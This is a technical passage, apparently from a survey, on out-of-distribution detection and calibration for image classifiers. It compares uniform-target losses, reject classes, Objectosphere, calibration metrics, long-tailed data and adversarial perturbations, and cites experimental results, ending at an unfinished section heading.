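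Putting the network's output first in the divergence changes the optimum to (50, 50), the tight central distribution that Malinin and Gales wanted for ambiguous inputs. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of such methods, lists their 2019 version with the order reversed. A reject class also solves the basic problem more simply. The classifier can split its probability evenly between cat and dog for a blurred animal, and put nearly all of it on the reject class for an unfamiliar object.

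#### The length of the feature vector

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) started from the same uniform target. Its Entropic Open-Set loss differs from the confidence loss only by the weight β and a constant. Dhamija et al. objected to a reject class because it requires the features of all outliers, even those that resemble a known class, to lie in one region.

One response is to use several reject classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a skin-disease classifier that gives each disease among its training outliers a separate class and adds up the probabilities of those classes. This worked much better than treating all the outliers as one class, but it requires labels for the outliers.

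Dhamija and colleagues instead used the length of the feature vector just before the logits. They had noticed that it was often shorter for unfamiliar inputs, even after ordinary training. If the last layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and the prediction uniform. A long vector can also give a uniform prediction in certain directions, but a slight change of direction may then make the prediction confident.

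For example, if two classes have weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the feature vectors (0, 10) and (0, 0.1) both give a confidence of one half. Rotating each by 10 degrees raises the confidence to 0.97 for the long vector but only to 0.51 for the short one. The researchers therefore added a second term, which pushes outlier features towards zero and known features above a minimum length, and called the result the Objectosphere loss. An ambiguous digit can then have a long feature vector between two classes, while an unfamiliar character has a short one.

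Dhamija et al. (2018) compared a reject class with their Objectosphere loss on a digit classifier that had only two features, so that the features could be plotted. They trained it with Latin letters as outliers and tested it on Devanagari characters. With a reject class, most of the Devanagari characters fell in the reject region, but many overlapped with digits, some at high confidence. The Objectosphere loss separated the Devanagari characters from the digits much more clearly.

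*Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) applied the Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere losses to a network that identifies 20 amino acids from the light they scatter. With the Objectosphere loss, 0.26% of results on known substances were inconclusive, 89% fewer than with the Entropic Open-Set loss.

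## What calibration measures show

Lee and colleagues call their classifiers "confidence-calibrated" in the title of their paper, but nearly all their experiments measure detection. They test calibration only in a short appendix, which reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of VGGNet classifiers as a percentage, calculated over 20 equal-width bins.

| Training method | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on SVHN |
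|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 18.45 | 5.30 |
| Joint confidence loss | 14.62 | 5.13 |
| Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | 7.07 | 2.80 |
| Joint loss with temperature scaling | 6.19 | 1.39 |

The joint loss lowered the ECE on both datasets, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it is "effective at calibrating predictions". But temperature scaling alone lowered it much more, by 11.4 points on CIFAR-10 compared with 3.8 for the joint loss, and only requires fitting one number after training. Combining the two gave the lowest ECE on both datasets. The appendix doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the 0.17-point improvement on SVHN could easily be due to chance.

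Part of the CIFAR-10 improvement probably came from better accuracy. The ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and it equals that difference if the network is overconfident in every bin. In that case, the ordinary network was 98.6% confident on average and 80.1% accurate, and the jointly trained one was 96.0% confident and 81.4% accurate. About a third of the improvement would then be due to accuracy, and the jointly trained network's mean confidence would still exceed its accuracy by 14.6 percentage points.

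All these figures are for in-distribution test images, so they don't measure overconfidence on outliers, the problem the method was meant to solve. On SVHN, the joint loss raised the detection rate for LSUN scenes from 46% to 99% while the ECE hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the ECE fell much further, but detection improved less.

### A general loss of confidence

A simpler explanation for the lower ECE is that any pressure towards uniform predictions might lower an overconfident network's confidence, which improves its calibration up to a point. Label smoothing applies such pressure without using outliers. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) write the label smoothing loss as a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropy and KL(U ‖ P), the divergence that Lee and colleagues use, with both terms computed on labelled images.

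Methods of this kind often improve calibration. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this for label smoothing and for focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut ECE from 14.98% to 5.66% for a ResNet and from 8.00% to 1.35% for a DenseNet. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that such methods work mostly by lowering confidence on every input.

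Training on outliers can have a similar effect on in-distribution images. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that Outlier Exposure significantly lowered a network's confidence on images it classified correctly. Generated outliers could do the same, especially if some look like training images. This is only an inference for the joint confidence loss, because Lee and colleagues did not compare it with label smoothing or a confidence penalty.

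Their temperature-scaling results provide a partial test of whether the joint loss only lowered confidence on all inputs. If it did, temperature scaling should make it redundant. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling made it nearly redundant, shrinking its advantage from 3.8 points to 0.9. On SVHN, however, the advantage grew from 0.2 points to 1.4. This suggests that the joint loss improved something a single temperature cannot, but confirming that would require repeated runs.

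### The right confidence for an outlier

A digit classifier has no right answer to give for a photograph of a ship, so measuring calibration on outliers requires a convention.

One convention is to treat an outlier's label as random, so any prediction is right with probability 1/K, which equals the confidence in the uniform target. The ideal classifier under the confidence loss is therefore calibrated for a mixture of in-distribution data and randomly labelled outliers. It is underconfident on in-distribution data alone wherever that data overlaps with the outliers. For example, with β = 1 and ten classes, the classifier gives a clear image a confidence of 0.91 in a region where in-distribution data is nine times as dense as outliers, although it is always right about such images.

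Hendrycks and colleagues instead count every answer on an outlier as wrong, so the right confidence is zero. Softmax confidence cannot fall below 1/K, and they propose stretching it to cover the whole range from 0 to 1:

rescaled confidence = (confidence − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

With ten classes, this rescaling turns 0.10 into 0 and 0.55 into 0.50, and leaves 1 unchanged. For the ideal classifier and an input whose label is certain, the result equals the probability that the input is in-distribution. The correction is slightly too strong for ambiguous inputs. An in-distribution image that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes should get 0.50, but rescaling gives it 0.44.

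The softened targets that Wan and colleagues proposed in 2026 fit neither convention, because they assign at least one class a probability above 1/K on an outlier. Giving "truck" a higher probability for a school bus may help detection, but it is good calibration only if calling a bus a truck counts as partly right. Their method learns a temperature but uses it only to set the training targets, not to correct the classifier's outputs at test time.

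### Calibration error on mixed data

Hendrycks and colleagues tested calibration on equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers. They held out 5,000 training images (10,000 for Tiny ImageNet), trained a classifier on the rest, and fine-tuned a copy with Outlier Exposure. They then fit a separate temperature for each classifier on the held-out images.

Their main measure is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. In the earlier example with an ECE of 0.11, the RMS error is 0.12. Each bin holds about 100 predictions instead of covering a fixed range of confidence. All the results below include temperature scaling.

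| Training data | Ordinary classifier | Ordinary, rescaled | Outlier Exposure | Outlier Exposure, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Outlier Exposure cut the calibration error by more than 40% on every dataset. Temperature scaling alone could not have done this, because a temperature high enough to correct the classifier's confidence on outliers would leave it underconfident on ordinary images. This result is better evidence than Lee and colleagues' ECE that a uniform target improves calibration, but it applies to real outliers, not generated ones.

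The SVHN row also shows that a classifier can detect outliers well and still be poorly calibrated. The ordinary SVHN classifier had the highest AUROC of the four in the detection tests, 98.0, but the largest calibration error here. It almost always gave house numbers more confidence than outliers, but it still gave the outliers far too much.

The benefit of this training depends on the proportion of inputs that are outliers. Suppose an ordinary classifier is 95% accurate on in-distribution images, with a mean confidence of 0.95 on them and 0.70 on outliers. Training with outliers lowers these confidences to 0.93 and 0.20 without changing the accuracy. If half the inputs are outliers, the difference between overall mean confidence and accuracy falls from 0.35 to 0.09. If only one input in a hundred is an outlier, the difference grows from 0.007 to 0.018, because the slight underconfidence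 on in-distribution images matters more.

Hendrycks and colleagues also state that training with outliers from the start gives better calibration than fine-tuning, with RMS errors of 6.15% and 9.50%. They report the same two numbers for FPR95, so the RMS figures are probably a copying error.

Mean confidence on outliers is a simpler measure because it requires no convention about which answers are right. Its target is 1/K for a network with K classes. But the average can hide a few dangerous cases. If a ten-class network gives 95 outliers a confidence of 0.10 and five a confidence of 0.99, the mean is only 0.14. A network that gives uniform predictions on everything would also get a perfect score, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy and confidence on in-distribution data. Lee and colleagues plotted the full distribution of confidence for a small SVHN network trained with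 CIFAR-10 images as outliers. Confidence was also low on datasets not used in training, but this network, too, was trained with real outliers.

### Finding the classifier's own mistakes

Low confidence should also warn users about ordinary mistakes, such as a cat labelled as a dog. In *OpenMix*, Zhu and colleagues tested whether training with outliers helps to find them. AUROC in their tests is the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. FPR95 is the percentage of mistakes that slip through at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. These are the results for a 110-layer ResNet:

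| Training method | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.1 | 43.3 | 84.9 | 65.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.0 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 71.1 |
| Reject class | 91.2 | 40.0 | 85.5 | 65.8 |
| Mixed images, uniform target | 87.1 | 61.8 | 82.5 | 72.9 |
| OpenMix | 92.1 | 39.6 | 85.8 | 64.2 |

Outlier Exposure made mistakes harder to find, raising FPR95 by 3.6 to 8.6 points across two datasets and three kinds of network. AUROC fell by at most 2.1 points, and for two of the CIFAR-10 networks the change was smaller than the variation between runs. With the same training, the CIFAR-10 ResNet accepted 5% of outliers instead of 52%. This may be a good trade-off for a system that receives many outliers, but Zhu and colleagues point out that most inputs to a deployed system come from known classes.

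*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* reports more mixed results for another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve for mistakes. It rose slightly on CIFAR-10 with all three networks, for example from 40.1 to 43.5 with the ResNet, and fell on CIFAR-100. Some of the rise may come from the extra mistakes that the CIFAR-10 networks made after Outlier Exposure, since this measure tends to increase when mistakes are more common.

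#### Why the two goals conflict

The best rule for catching mistakes rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is too low. The best rule for catching outliers rejects it when the density of in-distribution data is low compared with that of outliers. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two classes on a line. Mistakes occur between the classes, where either label is plausible. Outliers can also lie beyond the classes on either side, where the classifier confidently predicts the closer class.

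A classifier trained with the uniform target uses one confidence score to reflect both how clear an image's class is and how likely the image is to be an outlier. The truck in the earlier comparison of scores is clear but has an even chance of being an outlier, so its ideal confidence is 0.55. A typical-looking animal that is a cat with probability 0.6 gets 0.60. The classifier ranks the animal higher even though it is more likely to be wrong about it. In practice, networks may also misclassify odd-looking images most often, in which case lowering their confidence on those images would help.

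Zhu and colleagues compare Outlier Exposure with label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced the ResNet's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 90.1 to 81.4, whereas Outlier Exposure left it almost unchanged. On CIFAR-100, the two methods did similar harm.

Xia and colleagues explain how label smoothing disturbs the confidence ranking. Let q be the true probability that the predicted class is correct, and α the fraction of the label that smoothing spreads over all K classes. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing adds a downward push of α(q − 1/K) to that class's logit. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the push is 0.09 if the prediction is certain to be right and 0.04 if it is right half the time. Training therefore lowers confidence more for predictions that are likely to be right than for doubtful ones. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifiers had to reject almost every image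 to keep the error rate among accepted images down to 1%.

This explanation doesn't directly apply to the uniform target for outliers, whose gradient depends on the network's prediction but not on whether an in-distribution answer is correct. It should apply where the outliers overlap the training data, because the two losses coincide there. A poor generator might therefore harm the ranking of mistakes more than a good collection of real outliers would, but none of these experiments tested the joint confidence loss.

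#### Mixing outliers with training images

OpenMix blends each outlier with a training image to make outliers more useful for finding mistakes. A blend that is 60% cat photograph and 40% outlier gets a label of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for a reject class. These blends train the network to assign lower confidence to an image that only partly resembles a class. At test time, the confidence is the highest probability among the known classes.

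The table shows that OpenMix's gains depend on both blending and the reject class. Training on blended images, with the outlier's share of the label spread uniformly over the known classes, did worse than ordinary training. Training with a reject class and unblended outliers ranked mistakes slightly better than ordinary training but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost two points. Together, blending and the reject class improved every measure in the table, and accuracy rose as well. However, OpenMix lost most of the benefit that training on outliers has for outlier detection. With OpenMix, the CIFAR-10 ResNet still accepted 40% of outliers, compared with 5% with Outlier Exposure.

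Better calibration does not reliably help to detect mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered a ResNet's AUROC for detecting mistakes on CIFAR-10 from 90.8 to 89.2 when they fitted the temperature on validation data. Fitting it on the test data raised the AUROC only to 90.9. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that suitable calibration techniques can help in certain tasks.

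### Weaknesses of the ECE

The ECE depends on how the researcher divides predictions into bins. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, call this a major limitation and note that the measure is also sensitive to small test sets. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin from 0.95 to 1 contains 100 predictions with confidence 0.96, all correct, and 100 with confidence 1.00, of which 92 are correct. The bin's mean confidence is 0.98 and its accuracy is 0.96, a gap of 0.02. Putting the two groups in separate bins gives gaps of 0.04 and 0.08, which average 0.06.

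If the ordinary network's mean confidence in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result was close to 98.6%, most of its predictions fell in the top bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) then mainly compares that bin's average confidence with its average accuracy.

The small bins that Hendrycks and colleagues used have the opposite problem and can overstate calibration error. If the true accuracy in a bin of 100 predictions is 90%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about three points, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an RMS error above zero. This cannot explain a drop from 22.3 to 4.8, but it makes small differences between low scores hard to interpret.

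A classifier can also have a low ECE without distinguishing its correct predictions from its mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each get 95 of 100 images right. The first gives every image a confidence of 0.95, so its ECE is zero, but a user can't tell which five answers are wrong. The second gives its correct answers a confidence of 1 and its mistakes 0.5. Its ECE is higher, at 0.025, but flagging every prediction with confidence below 0.9 would catch all its mistakes. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues added the soft F1 score to their tests, which rewards low confidence on mistakes and high confidence elsewhere. The first classifier's soft F1 score is 0.05 and the second's is 0.67. On their mixed data, Outlier Exposure raised the score from 39.9% to 69.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 52.8% to 65.8% for CIFAR-100.

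The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, also prefers the second classifier. Applied to the question of whether each answer is right, it is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0125 for the second, where lower is better. *VOLTA* (2026) reports it as

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty measures the difficulty of the data and is 0.0475 for both classifiers. Resolution measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes, and reliability is the calibration error. The first classifier has zero for both. The second has a resolution of 0.0475 and a reliability term of 0.0125, so its calibration error worsens its score by much less than separating right answers from wrong ones improves it. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues report this breakdown for their calibration tests.

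### Using outliers only for calibration

Outliers can also improve calibration without any change to the classifier's training. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks, including mammograms and chest X-rays, and compared ways of correcting the models' confidence after training. For some corrections, they added unrelated photographs of textures to the data used for fitting. Adding about one texture photograph for every ten ordinary calibration images usually worked well.

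Temperature scaling with these extra images was among the best methods for single classifiers when the test images came from changed conditions, such as a different scanner. It did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for such changes. After such corrections, no special training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. The comparison did not include the confidence loss, but it suggests that corrections after training can achieve much of what a training loss does for calibration, and more easily.

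The extra texture images sometimes made calibration substantially worse on ordinary test data. A likely reason is that they raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every input, even where the classifier was already well calibrated. For ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, the textures often made calibration worse under changed conditions too, and Roschewitz and colleagues recommend leaving them out.

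## Settings the method handles poorly

When a classifier trained with a uniform target fails, the cause could be either the target or the training outliers. Changing one while keeping the other fixed often shows which. In some settings, the features the network has learned matter more than either.

### Near outliers

Outliers that resemble the training classes are still the hardest to detect. CIFAR-100 images can be such outliers for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. The noise results below come from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, and the other results come from Bitterwolf and colleagues. FPR95 is the percentage of outliers accepted.

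| Classifier and test outliers | Training outliers | FPR95: ordinary | FPR95: low-confidence training | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: low-confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | Noise | 71.5 | 72.0 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 60.4 | 54.1 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.9 | 26.1 | 87.8 | 94.8 |
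| CIFAR-100, tested on CIFAR-10 | Noise | 85.6 | 85.5 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-100, tested on CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 80.6 | 84.6 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100, tested on CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 82.0 | 79.8 | 75.3 | 79.5 |

Training on noise did not lower the CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on near outliers, which stayed at 76%. Training on varied photographs from OpenImages helped slightly in one direction and did slight harm in the other.

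The formula for the best possible prediction suggests why. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network's features are too coarse to separate wolves from dogs, so it must give both the same prediction. Dogs make up 10% of the training images. If wolves make up 0.01% of the training outliers and β = 1, dogs outnumber wolves a thousand to one, and the best confidence for either animal is 0.999. If wolves made up 5% of the outliers, the best confidence would fall to 0.70 for both. The loss can lower confidence on wolves alone only if the network learns to distinguish them from dogs.

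A classifier trained with a reject class for the same OpenImages photographs did about equally badly when scored by the highest known-class probability, so the uniform target doesn't seem to be the problem here. Changing the outliers made a much larger difference than changing the target. The best results came from 80 Million Tiny Images, but both CIFAR datasets were drawn from that collection, so it probably includes many pictures of the test classes.

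The same advantage hardly helped the CIFAR-100 classifier at the usual threshold, although its AUROC rose by four points. That classifier gets about a quarter of its test images wrong and is presumably unsure about many more. A threshold that accepts 95% of the test images has to be low, so most of the near outliers pass it too. Better training outliers can't do much about this unless the classifier improves.

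The evidence that choosing harder outliers helps is weak. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested NTOM, which selects difficult training outliers and assigns them to a reject class. When trained on CIFAR-100, it accepted 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images as in-distribution, with an AUROC of 62.4. NTOM also used a different network, so the outlier selection may not explain the poor result.

Even a varied collection of outliers can fail if it was resized with a different interpolation method from the training images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a network could then separate the two perfectly during training and learn nothing that helped it detect the test outliers. Generated images carry a similar risk, because a generator may leave traces that are easier to learn than the content of the picture.

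### Classes of unequal size

If 90% of a classifier's training images show cats and 10% show dogs, the right prediction for an image that reveals nothing about which animal it shows is 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The uniform target is 0.5 for each, so the divergence term penalises the correct prediction by 0.51.

The method handles imbalanced classes poorly. If a classifier's training data contains nine times as many cats as dogs, an even prediction is already the right output for an image whose appearance is nine times as common among dogs as among cats, since that evidence exactly cancels the difference in class size. The uniform target therefore gives outliers the same output as images with fairly strong evidence for the rare class.

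*Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if an outlier's appearance is independent of the known classes, the probability of each class given that outlier equals the class's share of the training data. With K classes, this is the uniform 1/K only when the classes are equal in size. The independence assumption is strong, and outliers that resemble a known class seem to violate it, because the appearance of a wolf surely makes "dog" more probable and "truck" less.

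#### Should the target follow the class sizes?

Replacing 1/K with the class shares would require changing the detection score as well. In the example, the target confidence for an outlier would be 0.9, so outliers would score higher than every dog photograph with a confidence below 0.9.

Jiang and colleagues change the score but not the training. Their version of the maximum-softmax baseline subtracts each class's share of the training data from its predicted probability and takes the largest difference. If the training data is 90% cats and 10% dogs, an outlier predicted at 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog scores zero. A clear dog scores 0.9, but a clear cat scores only 0.1, which is lower than the 0.4 for an image on which the classifier is evenly split. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, this correction raised the average AUROC only from 60.0 to 60.7.

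Other scores gained more. GradNorm measures how strongly the divergence from uniform would change the network's weights. Replacing the uniform distribution with the class shares raised its AUROC from 71.3 to 76.1. For ODIN, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the score by a factor that is zero when the prediction points in the same direction as the class shares, which raised the AUROC from 60.7 to 77.7.

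Researchers disagree about using class shares as a training target. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (2023), Miao, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that several studies found such targets more effective than the uniform one. They object that these targets can strengthen a network's existing bias towards common classes, and that nobody knows the right distribution for future outliers. They prefer a reject class. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) also favours a reject class and calls the uniform distribution an ineffective prior for long-tailed data.

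#### A reject class has the problem too

A reject class removes the need to choose a distribution over the known classes, but rare classes are still at a disadvantage. Suppose cats make up 90% of the in-distribution data and dogs 10%, and each class's density at a typical example is ten times the outlier density there. After weighting by class size, the in-distribution density is nine times the outlier density at the typical cat but only equal to it at the typical dog. With β = 1, the ideal probability of being in-distribution is therefore 0.9 for the cat and 0.5 for the dog. If the classes were the same size, it would be 0.83 for both.

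Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, found the corresponding errors in three detectors trained in different ways. The detectors tended to reject images from rare classes, and the outliers they accepted were mostly ones that the classifier had assigned to common classes. To correct for this, they multiply the learned probability of being in-distribution by

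Σ γ_k(x) · p(k | x, in) / π_k,

where π_k is the share of class k in the training data and γ_k(x) is a positive factor. In the example, the multiplier should be 1.67 for the dog and 0.93 for the cat. Treating γ as a constant 1/K would give 5 for a clear dog, and 5 × 0.5 is not a possible probability. They therefore learn γ and penalise products above 1. The correction operates only during training, so it adds no work when the detector is in use.

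#### Results on long-tailed data

The standard tests use long-tailed datasets, in which a few common classes supply most of the images. In the usual long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, the largest class, airplanes, has 100 times as many training images as the smallest, trucks. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared detectors trained on the balanced and long-tailed versions. Outlier Exposure's AUROC fell from 96.7 on the balanced version to 89.9 on the long-tailed one, and its accuracy from 92.8% to 73.3%.

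The uniform target still did far better than an ordinary classifier, whose AUROC fell from 85.9 to 72.3. NTOM, which has a reject class, held up better as a detector, with an AUROC of 92.9, but its accuracy was only 66.4%.

Some of this decline could be due to having less data. The long-tailed version has about 12,400 images instead of 50,000, because its class sizes shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing balanced and unbalanced versions of ImageNet with the same total number of images. GradNorm and the energy score still did worse on the unbalanced version.

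Wang and colleagues plotted the network's features and saw horses and ships, two of the rarer classes, overlapping heavily with outliers. Three standard corrections for unequal classes, applied on top of Outlier Exposure, did not raise its AUROC. Later methods tackle the overlap more directly:

- PASCL, the method of Wang and colleagues, pushes the features of rare classes away from those of outliers. It leaves common classes out of this step because they would otherwise dominate it.
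- The balanced energy loss comes from Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*. It first runs a trained classifier on the outliers and counts how many fall in each class. If 80% are called cats and 20% dogs, an outlier predicted as a cat with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.74, and one predicted as a dog with the same probability gets 0.26.
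- COCL, the method of Miao and colleagues, adds a reject class, learns a reference point for each rare class, and pushes outliers away from common classes. It also adjusts the logits at test time.

Miao and colleagues found that replacing the uniform target with a plain reject class barely changed the AUROC on long-tailed CIFAR-10, from 89.8 to 89.9. With logit adjustment, a standard correction for class sizes, the uniform target scored 89.5 and the reject class 91.6. The reject class therefore seems to help mainly when something else corrects for the unequal class sizes.

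*Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) lists these methods alongside two that start from a pretrained network. The first three columns give AUROC. FPR95 is less reliable to compare across papers, because Wang and colleagues report 34.8% for Outlier Exposure on long-tailed CIFAR-10, while Miao and colleagues report 53.2%.

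| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Accuracy on the rarer half of CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 89.8 | 72.9 | 66.3 | 62.8 |
| PASCL | 91.0 | 73.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Balanced energy loss | 92.6 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 77.5 |
| COCL | 93.3 | 78.3 | 69.9 | 77.9 |
| Pretrained network, plain confidence | 94.1 | 79.0 | 72.3 | 78.1 |
| Pretrained network with graph | 97.4 | 85.1 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

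The graph method links each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space and combines its features with theirs. Its training loss still uses a uniform target for outliers, yet the method had the highest AUROC on all three datasets. This is fairly good evidence that the target isn't the main obstacle. Without pretraining, adding the graph lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.8 to 84.3. Much of the method's success therefore depends on better features.

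These results probably overstate how well the pretrained networks perform. For the CIFAR tests, the networks were pretrained on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, which has many ships and trucks, so pretraining had already covered classes that were rare in the training set. The graph method also builds its test graph from a collection of test images that includes both in-distribution images and outliers. A system that receives one image at a time would not have this collection.

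Detection is particularly poor when the outliers resemble the training data and the training classes are unequal in size. With long-tailed CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as test outliers, Outlier Exposure's AUROC was 62.2, and even the graph method accepted 70.6% of the outliers.

Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) argue in *MARVEL* that learning from outliers through Outlier Exposure takes up network capacity needed to tell rare diseases apart. Their system trains three classifiers: one favours common classes, one favours rare classes and one favours neither. A separate component only distinguishes outliers from in-distribution images. They report mean FPR95 reductions of 8.5% on retinal images, 13.0% on skin images and 36.9% on tissue slides, compared with earlier methods.

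### Familiar classes under new conditions

A new camera or a foggy day can produce unfamiliar images of familiar classes, a change researchers call covariate shift. Training on outliers can make a classifier worse at recognising these images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Li and colleagues described earlier, it lowered accuracy on altered images by more than ten percent.

Even an ideal classifier would be less confident on inputs that resemble the training outliers. Suppose blurred photographs are nine times as common among the training outliers as blurred dogs are in the training data. With β = 1 and ten classes, the ideal classifier gives a blurred dog a confidence of only 0.19. It should still predict the right class, so any loss of accuracy has to come from how real networks learn.

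Training on outliers can harm ordinary classification. In *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) blame three effects, which they call contradictory gradient, false likelihood and distribution shift. Wang and colleagues point to a more specific mechanism in batch normalisation, whose averages include the training outliers. For example, if a feature averages 1 on in-distribution images and 3 on an equal number of outliers, the layer subtracts 2, but subtracting 1 would be better for a classifier that mostly receives in-distribution images. To fix this, they give classification its own normalisation and output layers, while outlier detection keeps the layers trained on both kinds of image.

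Both mechanisms concern accuracy in general. They might also account for losses on altered images, but neither paper's argument shows that they do.

A simple precaution is to add altered copies of the training images, with their labels, but this works only for changes that the developers anticipate. If blurred dogs became as common in the training data as blurred photographs are among the outliers, the ideal confidence would rise from 0.19 to 0.55. Removing blurred photographs from the outliers would help for the same reason, so the outlier samples cause at least part of the problem.

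Researchers also disagree about what a detector should do with such images. Li and colleagues want a classifier to recognise a blurred dog. Anudeep and Sundaresan include corrupted medical images among the outliers their detector should catch, so that a clinician can look at them. Both choices seem reasonable for their purposes, but a single confidence value can't serve both. A network with a separate in-or-out output can report "probably a dog" and also flag the image, whereas training toward a uniform target combines the two signals.

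### Inputs altered by an attacker

An attacker can change an outlier slightly to make the classifier confident about it. The uniform target offers little protection, because the loss constrains the prediction only at the outlier itself, not at nearby points.

Suppose a two-class network assigns an outlier a probability of 0.50 for each class, and the gap between its logits changes by an average of 0.05, up or down, for each unit of change in a pixel value. If an attacker moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the gap, the gap grows by 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.05, or about 4.6. Confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.99, though the picture looks almost the same.

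Training on ordinary boundary samples does not reliably keep the classifier's confidence low on inputs chosen to raise it, as Meinke and Hein showed with their noise attacks. ACET addresses this problem for noise images by searching near each image for the input that gets the highest confidence and training on that input. ACET keeps the goal of low confidence and changes only the training inputs, so the weakness lies mainly in the samples.

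Hein and colleagues also attacked ordinary test images, changing each one to make the classifier confident in a wrong class. They allowed a change of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. None of the networks had trained on such images. The table gives mean confidence in percent, and the last column gives the AUROC for telling unaltered test images from attacked ones.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Plain noise (CEDA) | Worst-case noise (ACET) | AUROC with ACET |
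|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 98.7 | 85.4 | 69.2 |
| SVHN | 100.0 | 99.5 | 36.9 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 86.3 | 26.7 |

Training on worst-case noise also lowered confidence on attacked photographs, which Hein and colleagues found somewhat unexpected. The drop was not enough for reliable detection. On CIFAR-10, confidence separated attacked images from real ones no better than guessing, and on CIFAR-100 the attacked images usually received higher confidence than the real ones.

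ATOM extends NTOM by attacking photographs from the outlier collection during training. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, this didn't consistently weaken detection of unaltered outliers. Trained with 80 Million Tiny Images, ATOM missed 7.8% of them on average for CIFAR-10, compared with 8.2% for NTOM. For CIFAR-100 the figures were 34.6% and 32.6%. ATOM missed 89.8% of near outliers for CIFAR-100, but NTOM did equally badly without the attacks. These figures don't measure how well ATOM resists an attacker.

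Searching for failures can't prove that a detector is safe, because a better search might find one. A certificate gives an upper limit on confidence for every input within a set distance. In the linear example, keeping confidence below 0.6 throughout the neighbourhood requires the average weight to be at most 0.0044, about a tenth of its original size. For a deep network, the calculation has to allow for the worst case at every layer, and the resulting limit is often much higher than the network's actual maximum confidence.

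Certificates and accurate classification are compatible in principle. Two different photographs usually differ by far more than 0.03 per pixel, so a classifier's predictions could be nearly flat around each outlier and still confident on its training images. Meinke and Hein's density model achieves something like this for noise, but not for near outliers.

### Large images, many classes and text

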